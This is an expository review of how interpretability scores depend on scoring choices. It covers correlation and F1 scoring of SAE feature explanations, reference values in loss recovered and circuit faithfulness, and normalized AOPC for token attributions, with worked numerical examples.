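Cunningham and colleagues argued that scoring on random text alone understates the features' lead. Much of the variation in a rare feature comes from a few large activations, which a small random sample will usually miss, and the features were sparser than their rivals. The features still came first on a test that should have put them at a disadvantage, which is better evidence than a win on top-and-random text alone. However, the random passages were not entirely random, because the researchers kept only those in which the activation varied. They also skipped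 any feature with fewer than 20 such passages among 50,000, so the rarest features were never scored.

### A lead that disappeared when passages were pooled

An earlier post from the same project, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, found that at layer 2 of the residual stream, the features scored no higher than the plain coordinates on top and random passages pooled, even though they beat every alternative on each set alone.

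A pooled correlation rises when an explanation separates active passages from inactive ones, and also when it separates active tokens from inactive ones within a passage. Some coordinates stay high throughout certain passages, such as passages made up mostly of numbers. An explanation like "numeric values, sequences, and lists" then separates the top passages from the random ones, although it predicts almost nothing about individual tokens.

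Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, splits the correlation into these two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\;r_w + \eta\hat\eta\;r_b$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the passage averages. A share $\eta^2$ of the true activations' variance lies between passages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the simulated activations.

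In a hypothetical example, suppose the simulator predicts the passage averages exactly for both a feature and a coordinate, so $r_b = 1$. The feature has 9 percent of its variance between passages and a within-passage correlation of 0.4. For the coordinate, these values are 64 percent and 0.1. If the simulated activations have the same shares of variance between and within passages, the feature scores 0.4 × 0.91 + 0.09 = 0.45 and the coordinate scores 0.1 × 0.36 + 0.64 = 0.68. The coordinate scores higher even though its explanation is worse at picking out tokens within a passage, with a quarter of the feature's correlation.

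The between-passage part can be large. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, Chen found that GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activations. Predicting each passage's true average for every token in it would have scored 0.288, though no simulator could do this because it requires the true activations. It is reasonable to credit a simulator for recognizing the right passages, but readers can't tell from a pooled score alone how much of the credit comes from this.

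The coordinates did well in the post, but in the later paper they were no more interpretable than random directions. This may be because the paper set their negative activations to zero and the post left them in, but neither tested whether this explains the change.

### Sampling across activation levels

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) objected that top-and-random scoring of a rare feature mostly tests whether a model can tell large activations from zero. A polysemantic neuron may also seem to have one meaning when only its strongest activations are shown. They therefore divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each.

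*Towards Monosemanticity* studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and an SAE with 4,096 features. Claude predicted activations on 60 examples of nine tokens each, half of them drawn from across the activation intervals, and the score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations. Importance weights corrected for the excess of firing tokens in these examples. For example, if firing tokens make up 1 percent of ordinary text but 40 percent of the test, each gets a weight of 0.01/0.40 = 0.025, and each non-firing token gets 0.99/0.60 = 1.65. The test then has enough firings to measure and still reflects natural frequencies, but one non-firing token counts as much as 66 firing ones.

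Claude predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons. One of the researchers also scored 412 intervals on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were for features and which were for neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. In another test, Claude used the explanations to judge which output tokens a feature or neuron promotes. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Half of the tokens were promoted ones in both cases, so differences in firing frequency could not change that proportion.

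Sampling passages across activation levels makes a test harder. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) asked people to find the one passage in five that did not activate a feature. Participants were right 64 percent of the time overall, but 78 percent of the time when the other four passages came from the feature's strongest activations.

Papers also differ in how they handle undefined correlations. Bricken and colleagues gave a score of zero whenever Claude predicted the same value throughout (usually zero), which counts against anything that rarely fires. When Bai and Ma plotted the random-only scores of a 12-layer GPT-2, they left out neurons that never fired on the sampled text, so rarely firing neurons drop out of the comparison.

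### Balanced samples, precision and F1

Detection, which asks only whether a passage activates the feature, usually avoids the shortage of firings by using equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages. Let $t$ be the share of firing passages that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of non-firing passages that it flags by mistake. The usual score is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(t + 1 - f)$$

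Nothing in this formula depends on how often the feature fires. That makes it convenient for comparing features with neurons, but it is less informative about ordinary text, where most passages do not activate a given feature. There, a user may care more about precision, the share of flagged passages on which the feature really fires. If it fires on a share $\pi$ of passages, known as the prevalence, then

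$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\pi t}{\pi + \pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $t$. Precision and F1 both fall as the feature gets rarer, even if the judge is just as good at recognizing it.

The following example is invented.

| | Feature | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which it fires | 1% | 20% |
| Firings the explanation catches | 90% | 80% |
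| Other texts it wrongly flags | 5% | 15% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.825 |
| Precision at natural frequency | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| F1 at natural frequency | 0.26 | 0.67 |

In 10,000 texts, the feature fires 100 times. Its explanation correctly predicts 90 of these firings but also wrongly predicts firings on 495 of the other 9,900 texts, so most of the firings it predicts don't occur. The neuron fires 2,000 times, and its explanation correctly predicts 1,600 of these firings and wrongly predicts 1,200 others. The feature's explanation has a lower miss rate and a lower false-positive rate, but its F1 score is about 0.26, compared with 0.67 for the neuron's explanation.

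Part of the neuron's F1 is due to how often it fires. Flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.33 for the neuron and only 0.02 for the feature. The general formula for normalized scores subtracts this baseline from each F1 and divides by the distance from the baseline to 1. The neuron still leads after this correction, with 0.50 against 0.25 for the feature.

### Fixing a common prevalence

Another remedy is to compute F1 as if everything had the same prevalence. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use such a calibrated F1 to match SAE features with the tags of posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They count a feature as active on a post if it fires on more than a share $\tau$ of the tokens, and take the best score over a range of thresholds:

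$$F_1^c = \max_{\tau}\; \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \dfrac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts the posts that have the tag and activate the feature, $FP$ those that activate it without having the tag, and $FN$ those that have the tag but don't activate it. The tag's actual prevalence is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is the common prevalence that the researcher chooses. The factor in front of $FP$ rescales the false positives to the number expected at $\pi_0$. For a fixed threshold, dividing through by the number of tagged posts gives

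$$F_1^c = \frac{2t}{1 + t + f\,(1-\pi_0)/\pi_0}$$

and the actual prevalence has dropped out.

The same formula can compare the two explanations in the invented example at a common prevalence. At 20 percent, the feature scores 0.86 and the neuron 0.67. At 1 percent, they score 0.26 and 0.10. The feature leads at any common prevalence because both of its explanation's error rates are lower.

When each explanation is better on one of the two rates, the choice of $\pi_0$ can decide which scores higher. Suppose one catches 90 percent of firings and wrongly flags 5 percent of other texts, while a more cautious one catches 50 percent and wrongly flags 0.5 percent. At a common prevalence of 50 percent, the first scores 0.92 and the second 0.66, but at 1 percent, the first scores 0.26 and the second 0.50. Their scores are equal at about 5 percent. Jørgensen and Hansen chose 0.1 percent after trying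 values on some of their data. This choice multiplies the false-positive rate by 999 and so heavily favors cautious matches, perhaps rightly for their purpose.

Calibrated F1 also doesn't show how the explanation would perform on real text. The invented feature's explanation can score 0.86 even if 85 percent of its flags there are wrong. Scores for rare items are also noisier, since recall estimated from 50 firings can easily be off by several points. Jørgensen and Hansen discard tags with fewer than 50 occurrences for this reason.

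None of these formulas corrects for poorly chosen non-firing text. The research group EleutherAI argues that random counterexamples test precision only weakly, and that this matters more as features become sparser and more specific. An explanation with a false-positive rate of 5 percent on random passages may have a much higher rate on passages about closely related subjects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard, checking whether a neuron fires on all and only the texts that its explanation covers. Even the explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates.

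The way software prepares a balanced test can also reveal the answers. Chen examined fuzzing tests, in which the judge sees passages with marked tokens, on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their explanations. For 500 GPT-2 features, non-firing passages had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, while firing passages had 1.9. A rule that only counts marks, given the number in non-firing passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using any explanation. The language-model judges scored 0.838, but they don't seem to have relied on this clue. When Chen equalized the number of marks, the score of the one original judge still available for testing changed by only −0.001, and a published gap between two dictionaries also barely changed.

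### One vote per feature or one per firing

Firing frequency also affects the average score across many features if each score is weighted by how often its feature fires. The best argument for weighting every feature equally is that firing frequency depends on the text as well as on the feature. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature that responds to DNA sequences. It would fire far more often in a biology archive than in a collection of novels, so a frequency-weighted average would change even though the explanation would be just as good. A researcher looking for a rare behavior also wants to know whether the corresponding feature is understandable, however seldom it fires.

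The argument for weighting by frequency is that the number of features devoted to a subject depends partly on the size chosen for the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. Their dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One larger dictionary had over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts.

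This splitting can inflate an equal-weight average. A dictionary might have one feature for "the", which scores 0.9, and 100 other features that score 0.5, for an average of 0.504. If a larger dictionary splits the first feature into 100 that each score 0.9, the average rises to 0.70 without anyone understanding the model better. Weighting by firings prevents this as long as the new features divide the old one's firings among them.

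The second argument seems stronger for comparing dictionaries of different sizes, but equal weights make more sense for finding features to study or monitor. Both averages can use the same judged passages, but a random sample of features may estimate the weighted one poorly because a few frequent features can have most of the weight.

### Reversals in real data

The post on Pythia-70M came closest to changing only how often a feature fires. An SAE feature has a learned offset, usually negative, that silences it unless its direction is strongly present. Removing this offset makes the same direction fire more often. When the researchers removed the offsets in one hidden layer, the directions still scored well above that layer's neurons on top-and-random text, but their explanations became almost useless on random passages. Adding similar offsets to neurons and random directions raised their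 scores slightly at most.

Bai and Ma trained small GPT-2-style models and fitted SAEs to them, and their data allow a comparison by layer. The table gives correlations multiplied by 100.

| Model and layer | Neurons, random-only | Features, random-only | Neurons, top-and-random | Features, top-and-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | 8.9 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Two-layer model, first | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 7.4 |
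| Two-layer model, second | 1.6 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Three-layer model, first | 3.1 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Three-layer model, second | −0.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Three-layer model, third | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 |

On average, the neurons score higher on random-only text and the features score higher on top-and-random text, as Cunningham and colleagues' argument predicts. But this result depends on the one-layer model, and without it the features lead on both kinds of text. The order changes only in the last layer, where the neurons lead on random-only text by 0.2, a difference of 0.002 in correlation. All the correlations are also very low, so this is weak evidence of a reversal.

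A much clearer reversal appears in CRATE, Bai and Ma's language model, which has sparse coding built into its layers. On top-and-random text, its neurons scored 7.9 on average, and features from SAEs trained on them scored 6.2. When Bai and Ma switched to a version of Anthropic's scoring, which used eight-token passages from across the activation range, the features scored 16.9 and the neurons 11.1. (They report the gaps as −10.2 and +34.8, which are totals over six layers.) They attribute the SAE features' low scores on long passages to sparsity, since nearly 99 percent of the activations are zero after an SAE processes them.

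Frequency may well be part of the reason, but the passages also shrank from 64 tokens to eight, and the explainer saw 42 of them instead of five, so the explanations were different. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that scores are sensitive to such settings. Researchers reopened the comparison between features and neurons in 2026, but nobody seems to have held the explanations, the judge and the passage length fixed while changing only the share of text that activates them. It is easy to construct an example in which frequency alone reverses the comparison, but no study appears to have found one in real data.

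## What counts as zero: reference values in reconstruction and circuit scores, 2024

Scores for written explanations depend on the text used to test them. Loss recovered and circuit faithfulness require no explanations because they are based on how a model's output changes when researchers replace some of its activations. Both scores depend on the reference value, the number that replaces a missing activation.

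### Loss recovered

Loss recovered weighs an SAE's damage to a model's predictions against the damage from removing the activations:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

The score uses the loss of the original model, the loss with the SAE's reconstruction substituted in, and the loss with the reference value substituted in. A high score can therefore mean that the SAE reconstructs well or that the reference value raises the loss a lot.

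Setting the residual stream to zero is very harmful because it deletes everything the earlier layers computed, including parts that hardly vary from token to token and that later layers rely on. The model may then predict about as badly as if it gave every token the same probability, which for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens produces a loss of 10.8. Replacing the residual stream with its average keeps those nearly constant parts, so it usually does less damage, and the same SAE gets a lower percentage.

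In this invented example, one model has SAEs at two sites:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Loss with the SAE | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Loss with zeros | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Loss with the average | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Loss recovered, zero | 97% | 90% |
| Loss recovered, average | 85% | 89% |

With zeros, the SAE at site 1 scores higher, although the SAE at site 2 raises the loss only a third as much. With averages, site 2 scores higher. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post, uses a score that involves no removal, $2 - L_{\text{SAE}}/L_{\text{orig}}$, and warns that it is not the same as loss recovered. On the invented numbers, this score is 0.90 for site 1 and 0.97 for site 2.

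At a single site, the reference value changes the size of the gap between two SAEs but not their order. If a second SAE at site 1 had a loss of 3.5, it would recover 94 percent with zeros and 75 percent with averages. It would differ from the first SAE by 10 points with averages but only 2 with zeros, which would make a clear difference look negligible.

### Converting loss into training compute

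*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) compared a new SAE design with the standard one, using loss recovered with zeros as the reference. In a 2024 online discussion of the paper, Leo Gao, who had led the work on SAEs for GPT-4, asked why zero was the right reference value. Gao guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90 percent of GPT-4's loss on this measure, although it has only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's abilities. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the measure was dubious and preferred averages, especially in the residual stream, but said the choice didn't matter for their result because it only rescaled the two designs' scores.

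In the other discussion, Lucius Bushnaq argued that the usual scores hide how badly SAEs reconstruct activations. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because a model needs far more training to get from 2.0 to 1.5 than from 5.0 to 4.5. Bushnaq proposed asking how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model with the SAE in place.

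The conversion requires a scaling curve, which relates a model's loss to its training compute $C$. A common form is $L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove and $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. If the original model used compute $C$ and a model trained with compute $C'$ would have the loss $L_{\text{SAE}}$, then

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - E}{L_{\text{orig}} - E}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

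With $E = 1.7$ and $\alpha = 0.15$, chosen only for illustration, the SAE at site 1 leaves the model equivalent to one trained with 25 percent of the compute, despite its score of 97 percent. The SAE at site 2 leaves the model equivalent to one trained with 61 percent.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites Gao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 with an SAE's reconstruction inserted predicts about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq knew of no better result and guessed that most SAEs preserve the equivalent of 1 to 10 percent of the original model's training compute, but couldn't convert most published scores into compute terms. Some papers omitted the original loss or the loss after removal, and converting a percentage score requires both.

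Gao supported the proposal. Nanda agreed with the criticism but thought the right scaling curve was hard to find, and usually reported the plain increase in loss. In the example, using $\alpha = 0.10$ instead of 0.15 lowers site 1 from 25 percent to about 13, which supports this concern. The conversion also requires knowing how smaller models perform. It can't change the order of two SAEs in the same model, since a higher loss always means less equivalent compute. Its main advantage over the plain increase in loss is in comparing SAEs in different models.

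### Rescoring the same circuit

With circuits, the reference value affects the raw result as well as the floor. Miller and colleagues examined how much this and other details of the test matter. They describe a test by six choices, including which units researchers remove, what they replace them with, and at which token positions. They found that seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

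Their main case was the circuit in GPT-2 for completing sentences with the right name. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its edges are the connections between components. The original work removed every node outside the circuit at the token positions the circuit specifies, replaced it with an average over prompts containing three unrelated names, and reported a faithfulness of 87 percent. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the test:

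- Removing all edges outside the circuit, instead of all nodes, raised the score substantially.
- Using activations from another prompt (resampling) instead of averages lowered it, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Treating all token positions alike also lowered it.
- Averaging over more prompts raised it steadily.

Removing all edges except the circuit's, at their specific positions, gave a median score well above 100 percent. This seems the fairest test because the circuit consists of only those edges at those positions. Other versions gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one.

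A circuit can score above 100 percent when the parts outside it lower the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose some heads add 5 to the model's preference for the right name and others subtract 2, so the full model's preference is 3. A circuit with only the helpful heads has a preference of 5 and scores 167 percent. This may explain why scores are higher when edges are removed than when nodes are. Removing nodes leaves all connections between the circuit's heads intact, while removing edges also cuts the connections between those heads that aren't in the circuit, some of which may lower the preference for the right name.

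The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. The original paper averaged the preferences over all prompts and then divided. Dividing for each prompt first gives much higher scores, because the denominator is tiny for prompts on which the full model has almost no preference. For instance, if the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0, averaging first gives 98 percent and dividing first gives 538 percent. Some real prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

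Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all of the model's activations with averages, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, both the model with all its activations replaced and the circuit were right 0 percent of the time, because the replacement activations carried information about a wrong sport. They note that this doesn't refute the original study, which was trying to find where the model recalls the fact, not a complete circuit.

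The choice of reference value does not always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add 1 to every sum. Replacing the activations of the heads responsible with zeros, averages or activations from an ordinary sum made the model return to ordinary addition on every problem. Because all three replacements had the maximum effect, this test could not show a difference between them.

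### Two correct circuits for one program

These tests rescored circuits that other researchers had already found, so they don't show whether the order of discovery methods depends on the reference value. Miller and colleagues came closer to testing this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One of these transformers outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling the edge's activation preserves this information, so a circuit without the edge is still correct, but replacing the activation with zeros destroys it, so the circuit has to include the edge.

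An earlier study judged three discovery methods, all based on resampling or an approximation of it, against the zero-ablation version of the circuit. None of them fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues tested against the resampling version instead and adapted two of the methods to remove edges rather than nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly, so the test no longer separated them. Although this is a toy case, it shows that a method can appear to fail because its search uses a different ablation from the test.

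They concluded that the reference value is part of the task's definition. Zeros suit a researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name at all, while averages suit one who takes that decision for granted. I find this persuasive for choosing between reasonable tests, but it doesn't explain why a score should depend on how many prompts go into an average.

Circuits can also differ for reasons unrelated to the reference value. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) used both zeros and activations from other inputs as reference values when running ACDC, a discovery method that tests edges one at a time and discards those with little effect. Changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer produced substantially different circuits.

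### The least harmful constant

One proposed remedy is to search for the best reference value instead of picking one by convention. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that removing a part can do damage in two ways. It deletes information that the model needs, but the replacement can also mislead later layers, either by resembling a different input or by contradicting the rest of the model. Only the first kind of damage measures the part's importance. They call the second kind spoofing, and reduce it by replacing part $A$ with the constant that does the least harm:

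$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; A \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's output on input $x$, $M(x; A \leftarrow a)$ is its output with $A$ set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. Zero and the average value of $A$ are both constants, and the expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from individual constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

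Li and Janson tested this on the name task in GPT-2. They also compared each method with counterfactual replacement, which takes activations from the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Optimal damage as a share of this method's, median part | Rank correlation with counterfactual damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random other input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
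| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median part of the model, zeros did about nine times as much damage as the optimal constant. By Li and Janson's argument, all of the excess is spoofing. The last column shows that the reference value also affects which parts look most important.

Li and Janson compared whole circuits that researchers had worked out by hand with circuits found by optimization. The optimized circuits had lower loss with every reference value, but the optimal constant narrowed the gap. On the name task, optimized circuits with fewer edges had 84 to 85 percent less loss than the handmade circuit with the other reference values, while the best circuit of the same size had only 29 percent less with optimal constants. On a second task, completing a date range with a later year, the advantage shrank from 70 to 84 percent to 42 percent.

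Among the automated methods, Li and Janson's own, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), found the best circuits at every size on both tasks with all four reference values. The comparison using optimal constants was somewhat uneven, however, because two of the other methods, including ACDC, could not search with such constants and were scored on circuits found with counterfactual replacement.

The optimal constant also has a drawback. Researchers must fit it to the task, so it can carry general information about the task, such as that the next word is a name. Using it measures how well the model could do without a part, rather than how the model behaves when the part fails.

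### Two benchmark scores with different winners

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues fixes the reference value by always using counterfactual replacement in the test. It also scores discovery methods instead of single circuits. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

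$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards higher faithfulness, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards faithfulness close to 1. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts of a model that help with a task and CMD for explaining everything the model does on that task.

The scores can disagree about which method is best. These are the results for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects:

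| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| NAP-IG | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| NAP | 1.69 | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Information flow routes | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Random control | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| EAP, searching with averages | 0.13 | 0.16 |

NAP and EAP use gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each node or edge, and the IG (integrated gradients) versions average the gradient over several steps. NAP-IG ranks first on CPR but behind five methods on CMD. EAP with averages scores below the random control on CPR but ranks fourth on CMD. On a private test set, NAP-IG again leads on CPR and trails the edge methods on CMD.

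The order of discovery methods does reverse, but the circuits changed along with the formula. Mueller and colleagues built the circuits for CPR from the parts with the highest scores and those for CMD from the parts with the largest absolute scores, which include parts that work against the right answer. The difference is clear from the numbers, because for any one set of circuits, CMD is at least the distance between CPR and 1. The NAP-IG circuits with a CPR of 1.87 would therefore have a CMD of at least 0.87. That is worse than the random control, so keeping the circuits fixed would have made the disagreement larger.

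The reversal is also not general. Averaged over all tasks and models, EAP-IG-inputs performs best on both scores.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD gives worse scores to methods that correctly identify the strongest opposing parts, because including those parts in small circuits lowers faithfulness and raises CMD. The objection has some merit for small circuits, though leaving those parts out would hide something the model does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) keeps both scores, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports only CMD.

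Both scores also give large circuits most of the weight. The benchmark applies the trapezoidal rule to the ten sizes to approximate the area, so circuits with at most 10 percent of the edges together count for about 15 percent of the total. The full model counts for 25 percent, and its faithfulness is 1 by definition. This is why random circuits still get a CPR of about 0.25, even though they are close to useless at most sizes. A method that finds excellent small circuits can therefore lose to one that finds better circuits at half the model's size.

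The public leaderboard also shows two averages over tasks, one of the plain scores and one of the scores after passing them through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that compresses large values. Suppose one method has CPR scores of 3.2 and 0.2 on two tasks and another has 1.6 on both. The first leads on the plain average, 1.7 to 1.6, but the second leads after the sigmoid, 0.83 to 0.76.

The benchmark's fixed reference value can favor circuits found using the same kind of value. Circuits that EAP found with counterfactual replacement usually score higher than those it found with averages or optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues say this is expected because the test also uses counterfactual replacement. They did not repeat the test with averages, which might shrink or reverse the advantage.

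### Random edge sets of the same size

A faithfulness score is easier to interpret next to the score of a random circuit of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. Each circuit was compared with 100 random sets of the same number of edges and beat all of them. This rules out size as the explanation, but the test is easy to pass because the random edges did not have to connect to each other, and a few percent of a model's edges chosen at random may contain hardly any complete path from input to output.

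The comparison also depends on what counts as part of the circuit. A common, more lenient test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. For the edges shared by all of a model's circuits, this test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. But in Miller and colleagues' name circuit, keeping more edges lowered the score.

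At equal size, ACDC's circuits were much more accurate than EAP-IG's, scoring 0.96 against 0.09 in Pythia-410M and 0.88 against 0.02 in Pythia-1.4B. But the comparison used the size of the circuits ACDC produced. With five times as many edges, EAP-IG reached 0.60 in Pythia-1.4B. The benchmark ranked EAP-IG highly but did not include ACDC, so the two results do not contradict each other, though the studies give very different impressions of the same family of methods.

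Makou and colleagues also found a small effect that depends on the reference value. They extracted separate circuits for rarer and more common tokens, then added the edges unique to one group to those shared by all groups. With resampling, this raised accuracy on that group by 0.016 to 0.029 more than on the others. With zeros, the difference was at most 0.012 and changed sign in two models. They attribute the advantage seen with resampling to the resampling itself. The evidence for this is mixed. With zeros, the three largest models fell to near chance, which left little room for any difference. With averages, the advantage in those three models was larger than with resampling, at 0.048 to 0.069, but not statistically significant.

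Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use a stricter random control. They remove the circuit and, separately, a random set of parts from outside it, with the same number of attention heads and the same number of MLP blocks (the layers that process each token separately). Their score is

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

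Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks did clearly better than this control on five of six tasks. But when Li and Subramani removed the circuit for a different task instead, accuracy fell almost as much. With circuits found by EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. A circuit can thus matter much more than a random set without being specific to its task. These experiments replaced removed components with zeros, and the conclusions held when Li and Subramani used averages instead.

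Random controls can also reveal that a denominator is too small to normalize by. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) measures how much removing a circuit reduces the gap between high-scoring and low-scoring training examples, as a share of the original gap. For one of its scores, the original gap was only 0.00485. Removing 250 random edges hardly changed the scores and left the examples in the same order, yet the normalized reduction was −61 percent because the gap grew by about 0.003.

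## Scores adjusted to the range each model can reach, 2023 to 2025

Rescaling can reverse a comparison between models, though not between two methods that share a floor and a ceiling on a single task. Each model has its own floor and ceiling, so a model can look well explained merely because its range is higher than another's. Researchers ran into this problem with two kinds of explanation: scores for how much each word of a text mattered, and the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers.

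### Removing words in order of importance

Attribution methods also work on text, where they score each token for its importance to the output. As in the deletion tests for images, researchers check these scores by removing tokens. The usual measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the drop in the model's output as tokens disappear one after another:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}(f, x, r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus r_{1:i}})\big]$$

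Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for a text $x$ of $N$ tokens, such as its confidence in a class, $r$ is an order of removal, and $x_{\setminus r_{1:i}}$ is the text without the first $i$ tokens in that order. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when the tokens with the highest scores go first, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the AOPC when the tokens with the lowest scores go first, so lower is better. (Some papers, such as *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), instead compute sufficiency by keeping only the top-ranked tokens.)

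*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses two linear models to show that perfect attributions can get different scores. Each model multiplies four inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. All four inputs are 1, so the true importance of each input is its weight, and both models output 1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |
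| Drops, most important input first | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Drops, least important input first | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 |
| Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Model 2 does better on both measures only because most of its output depends on one input. The two scores are also the limits of the AOPC for each model, since no order of removal can do more damage than the first or less than the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale by them:

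$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lower}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{upper}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lower}}}$$

Comprehensiveness can range from 0.50 to 0.75 for Model 1 and from 0.35 to 0.90 for Model 2, and after rescaling both perfect attributions score 1.0. Rescaling can also reverse the order of two scores. Suppose an attribution for Model 2 wrongly ranks the fourth input above the third. Its drops are 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.775, higher than the 0.75 of the perfect attribution for Model 1. After rescaling, the flawed attribution scores 0.77 and the perfect one 1.0.

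Interactions between inputs can give two models ranges that don't overlap. Edin and colleagues also compare a model that outputs 0.7 if either of its first two inputs is present, plus 0.3 if either of the last two is, with a model that adds each amount only if both inputs in the pair are present. Comprehensiveness can range from 0.325 to 0.60 for the first model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the second, so the worst possible attribution for the second model scores higher than the best possible one for the first.

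### Finding the limits

Computing the score exactly requires trying every order of removal, about 479 million for a text of 12 tokens. The output depends only on which tokens are missing, so 4,096 runs of the model would cover every subset of the 12 tokens, but that number doubles with every extra token. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search. It tries removing each token first and keeps the $B$ choices with the largest drop. For each of these, it tries removing every remaining token next, again keeps the $B$ sequences with the largest total drop, and repeats this until no tokens remain. A second run keeps the smallest drops to find the lower limit.

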